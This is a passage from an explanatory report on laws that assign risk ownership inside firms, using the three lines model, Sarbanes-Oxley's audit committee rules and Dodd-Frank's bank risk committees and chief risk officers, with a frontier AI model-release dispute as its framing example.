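# Laws that decide which part of a company owns a risk, from finance and drug manufacturing to frontier AI

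## What it means for a law to decide who owns a risk inside a firm

A company normally decides for itself which of its people manage which risks. A mandate is a legal rule that takes away part of that choice by requiring the company to have a particular committee, officer or unit, or to give it a particular power. Three American examples are well established. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 puts the audit committee of a listed company's board in charge of the outside auditor, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules under it require large banks to have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer, and the rules for drug manufacturing require a quality unit that can reject a batch. Legislators and regulators have since begun to write rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some of those rules also govern the company's internal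 organization.

Mandates matter most when people inside a company disagree. Suppose a frontier developer has a new model ready. The product department wants to release it on Thursday, because customers are waiting and a competitor released something similar last month. The team that tests models for dangerous abilities has some results it cannot explain, and wants another month. The head of product thinks release dates are a product matter, while the head of testing thinks nobody may release a model whose risks the company does not understand. Each can cite an internal policy. The chief executive has promised in public to put safety first, but has also approved the date. They are all being reasonable, but they disagree about who gets to decide.

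This kind of confusion can arise in real AI companies. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) notes that it is not always clear who in such a company is responsible for managing risk, and lists the researchers and engineers first among the candidates.

### Five things that "owning" a risk can mean

Part of the trouble is that people use "own" to mean different things, so the head of testing and the head of product may both be right when each says "we own this risk."

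In the narrowest sense, owning a risk means managing it day to day, for example by filtering the training data, fixing a flaw or restricting who can use the model. Specialists usually call this risk ownership, and it tends to fall to the people whose work creates the risk, since they are the ones who can change it. A decision right, by contrast, lets its holder make a particular choice, such as releasing a product, that others in the company cannot lawfully make instead. An engineer may manage a risk for a year without having any say in whether the company accepts the risk that remains.

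Monitoring means watching and measuring the risk from outside the group that creates it, and objecting when it looks too large. Someone monitoring the new model would ask whether it is dangerous. Assurance is an independent check, reported to the board, on whether risk management works, which here means whether the company has a good way to tell if the model is dangerous. Finally, answering for the risk afterwards might mean explaining the release to a court, or losing a bonus or a job.

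One person could hold all five, as the founder of a very small company probably does. A larger company divides them among several people, and some of the resulting combinations are bad. For example, a safety lead may have to answer for a harmful release that they had no power to stop. Other people also bear the consequences when a head of product makes decisions but never has to answer for them.

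### The three lines model

One standard way to divide these jobs is the three lines of defense, which Schuett describes as best practice in many industries. In the older version, management control was the first line, risk and control monitoring the second, and independent assurance through internal audit the third, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *3 lines of defense model for risk management gets major update*. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised the scheme in 2020 and dropped the word "defense". Its position paper, *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, places the five kinds of ownership roughly as follows.

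| Kind of ownership | Who holds it in the model | In the release dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the risk | First line: the staff who make and deliver the product | Engineers and the product department |
| Deciding on it | Management, within the appetite for risk that the board sets | Open: the heads of product and testing and the chief executive all belong to management |
| Monitoring it | Second line: specialists in risk, compliance, security or quality | The testing team |
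| Assuring the board | Third line: internal audit | An auditor who reviews how the company tests and releases models |
| Answering for it | The board, to outside stakeholders; management, to the board | The directors and the chief executive |

The IIA's model is weakest on who decides. First-line staff lead and direct the work, while second-line staff offer expertise, support, monitoring and "challenge", which does not include a veto. The IIA leaves management and the board to assign roles in each company, so a developer could adopt the model in full and still have the same argument about who decides. The model does provide for taking that argument to the board, which sets the appetite for risk and can receive reports directly from the people who monitor it.

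Under the model, giving a risk team real power also makes it less independent. The IIA's companion explainer, *The Three Lines Model*, says that staff who set risk limits or write policy are "in the kitchen making sausages" and have become part of management, whatever the organisation chart looks like. The position paper also says that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, even if they report to the board. So if the testing team gains the power to block a release, somebody else has to check how well the team uses it. The IIA applies this reasoning to its own members. An internal audit chief who takes on compliance duties can no longer give independent assurance about compliance, and the board must get it from a qualified third party.

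A board needs this because its directors often meet only a few times a year and have other jobs. According to the explainer, there are two degrees of separation between a company's owners and what happens inside it. Asking managers gives the directors only some confidence, because the managers are describing their own work.

The IIA cites regulated financial institutions as an example of organisations where statute requires separate reporting lines to the board, but says that even there first-line managers remain responsible for managing risk. On this view, a law that creates a chief risk officer adds a second-line officer who monitors the bank's risks and can report to the directors, but it does not make that officer the owner of those risks in the narrow sense.

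Critics had complained that "lines" suggested silos and uncrossable boundaries, and in its 2020 revision the IIA allowed a single team, or even one person, to combine first-line and second-line roles. That is sensible for a small charity but less suitable where the people who build a model also judge whether it is safe. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), written for AI developers, instead recommends policies that separate the management of development from the management of testing, so that a company can correct its course independently. Schuett argues that the three lines might help an AI company find gaps in its coverage of risks, make its practices more effective and let its board oversee management better.

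### Authority in law and authority in the workplace

Suppose a legislature fills the gap by giving the decision to the testing team. The argument may continue, because an occupation can win control of a task in law without winning it in the workplace. The sociologist Andrew Abbott drew this distinction in *The System of Professions* (1988), a study of how expert occupations compete for control over work. *Workplace assimilation and professional jurisdiction* (Johannessen, 2018) reports his view that the boundaries between occupations are fairly sharp in law but far fuzzier at work. A key reason is that people learn a practical version of their colleagues' expertise on the job and start to use it, as Johannessen saw nurses do with physicians' work in a Norwegian emergency clinic. A statute fixes who may claim a task, but the people in the workplace settle who does it and whose judgment is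 followed. Abbott had already found an example among American lawyers, whose national association made agreements about who could do what with insurance adjusters in 1939, accountants in 1944 and other rival occupations. *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (Abbott, 1986) concluded that such agreements "had little to do with workplace reality".

Abbott wrote about whole professions. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) is a closer test of what happens inside a single organisation. It follows what became of the authority of two groups that had equal authority on paper at a large American research university. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials in the laboratories, and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones. The two groups had the same kind of legal mandate, comparable qualifications and, in 71 laboratories, the same researchers to supervise, but they differed in which tasks they kept.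 The biosafety officers concentrated on expert work, reviewing research plans and inspecting once a year, and left waste collection and emergency clean-up to contractors and others. The health physicists did everything themselves, including the dull and dirty work, so they were in each laboratory two or three times a month.

Eastern then tried to move responsibility for compliance from the biosafety officers and health physicists to the academic departments. Both groups quietly resisted by carrying on as before and declining to write down what they knew. Researchers grumbled about both groups, but complained to managers only about the biosafety officers. The managers made the biosafety officers standardise their work and let generalists oversee it, while the health physicists kept control of theirs.

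Huising describes this as the difference between formal authority, the right to give orders, and manifest authority, the capacity to get people to follow them. The health physicists had earned manifest authority by knowing how each laboratory ran and by being useful to the people in it. The study covers only two small groups at one university, and the groups dealt with different materials. Still, the biological hazards were less well understood, and one might have expected that to strengthen the biosafety officers' position.

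A testing team with a statutory veto could end up like the biosafety officers. If engineers think its objections are ill-informed, they can get around the team by bringing it the model three days before launch, calling the release a "preview", or complaining to the chief executive until someone narrows the team's job. A law can at most allocate authority on paper, and that allocation settles who decides only when the parties treat it as final in practice.

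### Four questions to ask of a mandate

How far a given mandate goes towards a settlement depends on what is in it. Four questions bring out most of the differences.

1. Does it name a function? A function is a standing part of a company with its own task, such as research, product, safety, compliance or internal audit. If a law merely requires "the company" to assess a risk, the company can hand the assessment to the department that most wants to ship.

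2. Does it give that function a decision right? A named officer may only have to be present, or to write a report that others are free to ignore. The drug maker's quality unit has something stronger, since it can reject the batch. It also matters whether anyone can overrule the decision, and whether the company may go ahead if the function has not yet made one.

3. Does it protect the function from those it checks? The IIA's terms for internal audit make a useful yardstick. The board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves and funds the audit plan, and can meet the chief auditor without management in the room, and the auditors can see whatever data they need. A testing team whose budget depends on the head of product has none of this, and may well hold a veto that it is afraid to use.

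4. Can an outsider verify what happened? It is easy for a regulator to confirm that a committee exists. It is much harder to learn whether the committee ever stopped anything, and for that the regulator needs a record of who objected, who decided and why. Otherwise the company can get by with symbolic compliance, adopting the structure while leaving its actual decisions as they were.

The last question can trouble inspectors even when nothing has gone wrong, as it did at Eastern. The university's reorganisation began with a 1999 visit from the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose inspectors found no major violations. But they were alarmed that nobody there could point to the roles and rules that had produced this good result, so they could not tell whether it would last.

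### Settling who decides and making the firm safer

A mandate might end disputes over which part of a company decides about a risk, and it might reduce the harm the company does. Either can happen alone, though people often talk as if one implied the other.

A law that let the head of product decide on every release after hearing from the testing team would settle the dispute completely, but the model would go out on Thursday with its odd test results still unexplained. Giving the decision to the testing team would settle the dispute just as well, and whether that made anyone safer would depend on the tests. A team with a firm veto and poor tests will let dangerous models through and hold back harmless ones. Engineers may also take less care once they know that another team has the last word, which is a good reason to keep the IIA's rule that the first line continues to manage the risk.

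A law can also make a company safer without specifying who decides what to do about a risk. If it requires only thorough testing, the tests could reveal a danger so obvious that the head of product also wants to delay. No one then has to settle who has the authority to decide, but that question will come up with the next ambiguous result.

The two outcomes also need different evidence. Huising's study follows complaints and control over work. It does not compare how many spills or infections occurred under each group, so it gives no reason to think that the health physicists' laboratories were safer. Evidence that a mandate has settled who has authority would include who signed the decisions, how often someone overruled the function, and whether the losing side kept appealing to the chief executive. Even this evidence can mislead. If nobody has used a veto in five years, product teams may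 have stopped proposing doubtful releases, or the veto's holder may be afraid to use it.

Safety is harder to measure, especially for rare disasters, because a decade often passes without one even under a bad arrangement. Smaller incidents are more common, but their count can rise after a mandate simply because the new function records problems that nobody recorded before.

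## Sarbanes-Oxley: the audit committee takes over the outside auditor

A company whose shares trade on an American stock exchange must publish its accounts and pay an outside accounting firm to audit them. The chief financial officer (CFO) and the finance staff prepare those accounts. Before 2002, finance executives at many companies also effectively chose the auditor, negotiated its fee and could replace it. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) explains that state law let the full board delegate its authority over the auditor to anyone, including the managers whose figures the auditor was checking.

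Suppose a CFO wants to count a large sale in this year's profit although the customer can still cancel it. An auditor who objects may lose the client and, before 2002, might also have lost a good deal of consulting work. Non-audit services to audit clients still made up almost 51% of fees in 2002. At the time, states licensed auditors, but the profession otherwise policed itself under a part-time oversight board that had little authority and that audit firms dominated.

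After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created a regulator for audit firms, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and barred those firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The Act also changed which part of the client company controls the auditor, which is why this report covers it.

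### Section 301, step by step

In Section 301, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, to bar stock exchanges from listing any company that lacks a proper audit committee. An audit committee is a small group of directors who oversee the company's accounts. The SEC issued Rule 10A-3 to do this in 2003.

Every member of the audit committee must be independent, which broadly means that they take no pay from the company except for serving as a director and are not otherwise affiliated with it. The CFO therefore cannot sit on the committee, and neither can a director who does paid consulting for the company.

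Mondaq's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Audit Committee Standards* (2003) explains that the committee is directly responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the auditor, who must report straight to it. The committee is also responsible for resolving disagreements between managers and the auditor over financial reporting. In the example above, the auditor can bring the doubtful sale to the directors, and the CFO has no lawful power to end the contract. The New York Stock Exchange had proposed similar terms in 2002. According to the Journal of Accountancy, its version gave the committee "sole authority" to approve audit fees and terms, along with any significant non-audit work by the same firm.

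Perkins Coie's *SEC Issues Final Rule to Implement Audit Committee Requirements* (2003) lists three further requirements that help the committee use that right. The committee must have a procedure for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including anonymous ones from employees, so a bookkeeper who thinks the sale is bogus can reach the directors without going through the CFO. It can hire its own advisers. The company must provide the money for both the auditor and the advisers. Without this last requirement, a CFO who controlled the committee's budget could leave it unable to pay for the advice it has a legal right to seek.

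The penalty is delisting, after the company has had a chance to fix the defect. Delisting hurts the shareholders the law aims to protect, so it is a blunt penalty. It suits a missing committee or a member who is plainly not independent, but it is hardly usable against a committee that meets on schedule and approves whichever audit firm the CFO recommends.

The mandate is strong on paper because it gives a named function the right to decide and protects that function with funding and independence. Companies must identify their audit committees in their annual reports, but outsiders cannot easily see who drew up the shortlist of audit firms.

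### Controls and expertise: sections 404 and 407

An auditor's opinion is more useful if the company's records are already sound. Section 404 covers internal controls, which are the policies, procedures and technology that keep records accurate and help prevent theft and fraud. Management must report on whether the controls work, and in most public companies the auditor must also attest to this.

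Section 404 lets a company keep weak controls as long as it discloses the weakness. Critics often described the section as an order to improve controls, but Coates and Srinivasan point out that it was not. A 1977 statute already required companies to have controls that gave reasonable assurance of proper accounts. Under section 404, managers still own the risk day to day, and the law relies on investors and lawsuits to make disclosure uncomfortable for them.

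Disclosing material weaknesses seems to have prompted many companies to fix them. One study in Coates and Srinivasan's review found that share prices fell by about 0.95% when companies reported a material weakness. Another followed 733 companies that disclosed one in the three years to the end of 2006. By the end of the first year 59% had fixed it, though 30% were still reporting the same weakness after three years.

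Other companies did not disclose the problem in time. Rice and Weber found that only 32.4% of companies that later had to make material corrections to their accounts had reported a weakness beforehand. In later work with Wu, they found that the companies that had not reported a weakness were less likely to face class actions, SEC sanctions or the loss of their managers than those that had. Their explanation is that managers who had not reported a weakness could plausibly say they had been unaware of it. If they are right, section 404 gives managers some reason not to look too hard for weaknesses.

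The direct costs of section 404 were high at first, averaging $5.9 million per Fortune 1000 company in the first year, by one estimate. The PCAOB relaxed the requirements for the auditor's attestation in 2007, and by 2012 companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for it. Congress permanently exempted companies worth less than $75 million from the attestation in 2010, and in 2012 it gave most newly public companies up to five years before they had to comply.

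Sarbanes-Oxley also aims to keep the committee informed and able to understand what it hears. Under section 302, the chief executive and the CFO must certify the company's filings and tell the committee about significant deficiencies in the controls. Section 407 requires the company to have at least one financial expert on the committee or explain why it has none. Directors who cannot follow an accounting argument tend to defer to someone who can, often the CFO.

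The kind of expertise appears to matter. DeFond, Hann and Hu looked at share prices in the three days around director appointments between 1993 and 2002. Prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts but did not react to the appointment of other financial experts or directors without financial expertise. Dhaliwal and colleagues found in 2010 that companies with accounting experts on the audit committee tended to make better estimates of the income and costs they book before cash changes hands. The link held for experts with shorter tenure and fewer other directorships, which suggests that busy or long-serving experts may add less. Neither result shows that section 407 itself improved anything, since the first covers appointments from before the rule and the second is a correlation.

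### Who actually hires the auditor

Section 301 requires the audit committee to choose the audit firm, and audit partners are well placed to notice whether the committee really does. *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010) reports interviews that Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnie Wright conducted in 2006 with 30 managers and partners at three of the four largest accounting firms.

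The auditors interviewed said that in 2000 they typically met with audit committees two or three times a year, and many committees treated their role as a formality. By 2006 they were meeting more than six times a year on average, and the directors asked aggressive questions. Yet management still had the most influence over appointing or dismissing the auditor. Some of the auditors thought chief executives had become more involved since the Act because they had realised how much an audit firm could affect the business.

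Committees were also less active in disputes than section 301 might suggest. About half of the auditors said that discussions with the committee did not help resolve disagreements with management. Auditors and management often reached a settlement first and then presented it to the directors. Wright saw some sense in this, since a committee cannot deal with every problem, but worried that the committee could miss important disagreements.

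Wright's explanation for management's influence was that managers work with the auditors every day, so directors listen to what managers think of the auditors. That is sensible, but a CFO who calls an audit team "difficult" may mean that it loses documents and misses deadlines, or that it keeps asking about the sale. A committee that meets every couple of months will struggle to tell which.

In a survey by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, an estimated 89.8% of companies said that the ability to work with management would be of great or very great importance if they had to choose a new auditor. Again, this could mean that companies want an auditor who behaves professionally or one who gives in to management.

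In some ways, the committees have grown into their powers over time. The American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited* summarises a newer set of interviews with 21 American Big 4 partners, who had an average of 26.8 years' experience. The partners described committees as more diligent, independent and technically capable than in earlier eras, with more informal contact between the auditor and the committee's chair. But they still thought that the chief executive or CFO often had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing the auditor, and that managers and auditors typically resolved contentious accounting issues before the committee saw them.

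Directors give a more favourable account. *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009) draws on interviews with 42 audit committee members, many of whom said they worked hard at monitoring and tried to avoid serving on ceremonial committees. The 22 experienced directors Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed for *The effectiveness of SOX regulation* credited the Act with strengthening the committee's monitoring. Directors have a reason to speak well of their own work, and auditors do not sit in on the committee's private discussions. Both groups may be right, because a committee can question the accounts much harder than it used to and still accept the CFO's view of who should audit them.

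Huising saw something similar among the biosafety officers, whose formal authority did not give them influence in the laboratories. An audit committee has one advantage over them, because a company cannot lawfully hire or dismiss its auditor without the committee's decision. A CFO therefore has to persuade the directors, and a determined committee can refuse.

### A test of power over audit fees

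*Who's Really in Charge?* (Beck and Mauldin, 2014) looks for evidence of influence in audit fees, whereas interviews show what people believe about influence. It uses the financial crisis and recession as a shock to fee negotiations that neither the CFO nor the audit committee caused. When business is bad, a CFO has a strong reason to push the fee down, while a committee worried about audit quality has more reason to resist. The size of the fee cut gives some indication of which side had more influence.

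Beck and Mauldin found larger fee cuts at companies with more powerful CFOs and smaller cuts at companies with more powerful audit committees. The CFO and the committee each influenced the fee mainly when the other was weak. Beck and Mauldin concluded that the relationship was more complicated than the regulations reflect, and doubted that a rule could force one structure on the negotiation.

Accounting Today's *Audit Committees Found to Have Little Influence on Audit Fees* reported this as evidence that CFOs still dominate. The headline overstates the fee results, in which a powerful committee facing a weaker CFO did make a difference. The results count against the idea that section 301 made every committee powerful merely by giving each the same legal right. They don't show whether a smaller fee cut led to a better audit.

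Moving the hiring decision may not affect auditors as Congress assumed. *Auditor Hiring Control* (2023) reports separate experiments with experienced auditors and with people who prepare accounts. Both groups saw management as more powerful when it controlled the hiring. But auditors who saw management as more powerful were more willing to challenge it, perhaps because they became warier. An experiment cannot easily reproduce the fear of losing a client worth millions, so this is a weak reason to give hiring back to the CFO. It does show that changing who hires auditors need not make them more independent.

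### Romano's objection and the evidence since

Roberta Romano of Yale Law School argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2004) that Congress had imposed the Act's governance mandates without good evidence that they would work. Romano and other critics also complained that the Act "federalized" corporate law, which had largely been left to the states.

It is reasonable to demand evidence for any mandate. A company that chooses a bad committee structure can drop it, and its rivals can choose a different one. If Congress imposes a bad structure on every listed company at once, they all suffer, and it is hard to tell that the structure is bad because no listed company has a different one to compare it with.

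Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act a decade after it passed, and they reject most of the complaint about federal power. Of 1,293 Delaware court decisions from 2002 to 2012, only fifteen referred to the Act, and none held directors liable for breaching standards it had created. But Coates and Srinivasan make an exception for the relationship between audit committee and auditor, where they say the Act significantly changed basic corporate law. So the critics were right about section 301, even if they exaggerated the reach of the Act as a whole.

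The review only partly answers Romano on whether the mandates work. Many studies link more independent audit committees to better audits and better financial reporting. Most of these findings are correlations, and careful companies may simply be more likely both to choose independent directors and to keep honest books. Coates and Srinivasan say researchers lack direct evidence that the Act's independence requirement improved reporting.

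The better causal evidence concerns section 404, because it did not apply to every company. Iliev compared small companies just above the $75 million threshold with those just below it in 2004. The companies that had to comply reported more conservative earnings, which suggests the rule restrained optimistic accounting. They also paid their auditors 86% more. Share prices rose at smaller companies when the SEC postponed their deadline, so investors in those companies apparently thought the rule cost more than it was worth. These results may not hold for the large companies that make up most of the market, because they could spread the expense over much larger revenues.

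Financial reporting improved across the market after 2002. Managers had increasingly used accounting estimates to make their earnings look better since 1987. After 2002 they did so much less, although some switched to adjusting real spending instead. The share of detected corporate frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24%. But it is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from stronger audit committees, because the new regulator, the consulting ban and stricter exchange rules arrived at about the same time, and investors were already alarmed.

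The regulator, the PCAOB, probably deserves at least some of the credit. DeFond and Lennox found that 607 of 1,233 small audit firms left the public-company market after the Act, and that the firms that left did poorer work than those that stayed. They attribute this to the prospect of PCAOB inspections. An audit committee that picked a better firm in 2005 may have done so partly because some of the worse ones had already left. Coates and Srinivasan find the research on the Act's net effect on welfare inconclusive, which is far from vindicating the mandates but doesn't support calling them quackery.

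### A lighter touch from the regulator in 2026

The PCAOB has been loosening its requirements for audit firms. One 2026 proposal would drop a 2024 requirement in its QC 1000 standard that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The board voted in September to ease QC 1000 (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

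The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, also plans to revamp the board's inspections of audit firms (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026). In August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

These changes concern audit firms and their regulator, not who inside a company hires the auditor. They could still matter to audit committees, because directors who get less reliable outside information about audit firms will depend more on what the CFO tells them. It is doubtful that directors use the outside information much now, since one study in Coates and Srinivasan's review found that companies did not switch auditors in response to PCAOB inspection reports.

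### One decision, not the whole of financial risk

Section 301 took the power to appoint, pay and dismiss the company's outside auditor away from managers and gave it to the audit committee. The choice of auditor is documented by a contract, a fee and a list of committee members, so a regulator can at least establish who formally made it. The CFO still prepares the accounts, runs the controls and makes the initial decision about how to record a sale. Managers also still decide how much the company borrows and what it invests in, within any limits the board sets.

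An audit committee with authority over the auditor can give the board better assurance about the accounts without making the business any less risky. Some of the directors whom Cohen, Hayes and colleagues interviewed feared that the focus on compliance was coming at the expense of proper risk management, and the financial crisis gave some grounds for that fear. Deloitte gave the investment bank Bear Stearns a clean audit report on 28 January 2008, and the bank failed on 14 March. One cross-country study found that banks whose audit committees had been fully independent before the crisis performed better during it, so the committees may have helped somewhat. But section 301, which gave Bear Stearns's audit committee power over Deloitte, did not empower it to limit the risks the bank's traders took.

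## Dodd-Frank: the board risk committee and the chief risk officer

After the financial crisis, Congress addressed the kind of risk that Bear Stearns's traders had taken. The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010, requires a large bank to have a risk committee, a group of directors who oversee how the whole company manages risk. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises the parent companies of large American banks, issued a regulation that also requires the larger banks to have a chief risk officer (CRO), an executive who monitors the risks that other executives take.

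Banks make money by taking risks, so the Dodd-Frank rules were not meant to eliminate them. Wishnick explains in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026) why a bank left to itself may take too many. Shareholders keep the gains when a gamble succeeds, but when it fails, the deposit insurance fund, other banks and the public bear part of the loss. A board that serves its shareholders perfectly may therefore choose more risk than is good for everyone else.

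Senators Schumer and Cantwell proposed risk committees for public companies in every industry, to protect shareholders. Senator Dodd's bill covered only large financial institutions and aimed to keep the financial system stable. The final Act mostly followed Dodd's bill.

### Which banks must comply

Section 165(h) of the Act, which now appears in the U.S. Code under *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, directs the Fed to require a risk committee at listed bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks) above a certain size. Section 165(h) does not mention a chief risk officer. The Fed added the requirement to have one in Regulation YY, which it issued in March 2014 to carry out section 165.

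| | Board risk committee | Chief risk officer |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Assets of $10 billion or more | No requirement |
| Regulation YY, 2014 | $10 billion or more | $50 billion or more |
| Amending Act, May 2018 | $50 billion or more | No requirement |
| Regulation YY, July 2026 | $50 billion or more | $50 billion or more |

A listed bank with $30 billion in assets therefore had to have a risk committee in 2016 but no longer has to. The 2018 Act raised the threshold for most of section 165's other standards much further, to $250 billion, although the Fed can extend them to banks above $100 billion. It did so in 2019, when it sorted banks above that size into four categories (*Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies*, Federal Register, 2019). The committee and CRO requirements are thus among the few parts of section 165 that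 still apply to a bank with $60 billion in assets.

### What the committee and the officer do

The current rule for banks with assets above $100 billion is in *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR). The risk committee must approve the company's risk-management policies, review them periodically, and oversee the limits, reports and controls that put those policies into practice. The committee can have no other job, so a bank cannot give this work to its audit committee. It must meet at least quarterly and keep full records, including records of its risk-management decisions.

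The committee's chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the bank in the previous three years and is not closely related to anyone who was recently an executive officer there. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The rule does not require the same independence or experience of the other members.

The CRO needs similar experience. The CRO oversees the setting of risk limits for the whole company, checks that the business stays within them, and tests the controls. The CRO must also report weaknesses and emerging risks to the committee, and is responsible for "resolving risk-management deficiencies in a timely manner". The CRO's pay must be consistent with an objective view of the bank's risks, which would make a bonus tied to trading profits hard to defend. The CRO reports directly to both the committee and the chief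 executive. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also applies these pay and reporting rules to banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

Suppose the head of trading wants to buy $3 billion of mortgage bonds, and the CRO thinks the bank will lose heavily on them if interest rates rise. If the purchase would break a limit, the CRO can object, tell the directors and press for a remedy. If it falls within the limits, the CRO can only argue against it. Regulation YY does not give the CRO the power to block the trade in either case. The closest it comes is making the CRO responsible for resolving deficiencies, but it does not expressly give the CRO authority over the people whose trades or systems are deficient. A bank may give its CRO a veto and may later withdraw it.

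When Regulation YY does assign a decision about new business, it gives the decision to management. For example, its rules on liquidity risk, the danger that a bank cannot find the cash to pay what it owes, require senior management to approve new products and business lines before the bank launches them. Senior management must also consider whether their liquidity risk is within the level that the board has accepted. The CRO may well take part in the decision, but the rule does not specifically require the CRO's approval.

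The CRO's guaranteed access to the board is valuable because no executive can lawfully insist on seeing the CRO's warnings first and softening them. But it protects the CRO less than Sarbanes-Oxley protects the outside auditor, whom only the audit committee can hire or dismiss. Regulation YY requires the bank to appoint a CRO but doesn't specify who chooses the CRO, who can fire them or who sets the risk department's budget. A chief executive who controls all three can discourage unwelcome reports.

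Wishnick's main complaint is that the Fed's rules for risk committees, apart from the provisions on liquidity, are almost all about procedure and do not tell directors to put the bank's safety ahead of its shareholders' returns. A committee could therefore follow every procedure in Regulation YY and still approve a level of risk that suits shareholders but endangers everyone else. Wishnick read the charters of the risk committees at the 16 largest banking groups and found that ten did not mention safety, soundness or financial stability. The same banks paid risk committee members in the same mix of cash and shares as other directors.

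### A test on banks that had no choice

Many banks had a risk committee or a CRO before the law required one, while others added them only afterwards. This difference let economists test the effect of the requirement. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that either the committee or the CRO had a causal effect on how risky a bank was.

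Risk fell almost everywhere after 2010 because the crisis was over, so simply comparing banks before and after the Act would have attributed the decline to the mandate. The study instead used difference-in-differences, which measures the change at banks that the law forced to act and subtracts the change at similar banks that had already done what the law asked. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis.

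The published article uses data from 2005 to 2018. An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), gives detailed estimates from data that end in 2015. It covers 94 listed banks that had at least $3 billion in assets at some point in its sample period. Of these, 52 were above the $10 billion threshold both when the Act passed and in mid-2014, when the Fed measured banks' size for the new rule. Thirty-eight of the 52 already had a risk committee in 2010, and the other 14 had to create one.

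The main measure of risk is the standard deviation of a bank's daily share returns, which reflects how much its share price moved from day to day. The averages were as follows.

| Banks above $10 billion | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 that already had a committee | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 |
| 14 that had to create one | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 |

Risk fell slightly less at the 14 banks that had to change than at the banks that did not, though it should have fallen more if the mandate had made banks safer. The 0.4-point gap was small enough to be chance, and it shrank to about 0.1 points after adjusting for differences such as size, profits and capital. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found much the same result when they counted only committees that stood alone, had an independent chair and met at least quarterly.

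The estimate for CROs looks more alarming, but it is weak evidence that compulsory CROs make banks riskier. Volatility at banks that had to appoint one was 0.4 points higher than the comparison implied, a difference equal to 23% of the median bank's volatility. Only four banks had to appoint a CRO, against 19 that already had one. The method also assumes that both groups would have followed the same path without the law, but their paths differed during the crisis. Risk had risen more at the banks that already had a CRO, so it had further to fall afterwards, which made the other four look worse by comparison. When the economists left out 2008 and 2009, the effect disappeared.

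Their second method, regression discontinuity, compares banks on either side of the $10 billion threshold. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, except that only the larger one had to have a committee. If the committee reduced risk, risk should drop suddenly at $10 billion. The economists looked at banks between $3 billion and $17 billion after 2010, comparing those that the law had forced to add a committee with smaller ones that still had none. Risk was between zero and 0.2 points lower above the threshold, again indistinguishable from no difference. They could not run this test for CROs because only three usable banks were near $50 billion.

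They then repeated the tests with other measures of risk, including losses on a bank's worst days, its chance of defaulting within a year, its trading in derivatives and its bad loans. One result in the 2019 version supported the mandate. The chance of default fell by 0.22 percentage points more at banks that had to create a properly constituted committee, a large difference given a median of about 0.41%. The regression discontinuity test did not confirm this result.

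The four economists summarise all 120 of their published estimates in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*. The committee or CRO was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the estimates and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant effect. Because the estimates reuse the same banks, they are far from 120 independent tests, but they still offer no support for the mandate.

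### How much the null result rules out

The failure to find an effect doesn't rule out a modest reduction in risk, which could easily go undetected when only 14 banks had to add a committee and four had to add a CRO. A large reduction would probably have shown up, at least for the committee.

The study also tests only whether adding a committee or a CRO reduces risk, not whether regulating existing ones helped. Both groups of banks came under Regulation YY, along with new stress tests and limits on trading. If the rule made existing committees more diligent, the comparison group became safer too, and the method would subtract out that improvement.

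The economists also could not observe how much power anyone had. They counted a bank as having a CRO if an executive had the word "risk" in their title, and they could not tell from public filings whether that person reported to the board. The reporting line may matter. They cite a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which found that banks whose CRO reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference.

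Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest two explanations for their result. Banks may have looked at their risks more closely, and some then took less risk while others took more, so that the changes cancelled out. Or banks may have complied only symbolically, by creating the committee and the office without giving them any power. The researchers note that close supervision by the Fed might make the second explanation less likely.

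Banks' annual statements to shareholders used the word "risk" almost twice as often in 2015 as in 2005, a possible sign of symbolism. But the increase occurred at banks that already had risk committees as well as at those that had to create them, and the LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) concludes that the mandate did not cause it.

### Why a board might want a risk committee anyway

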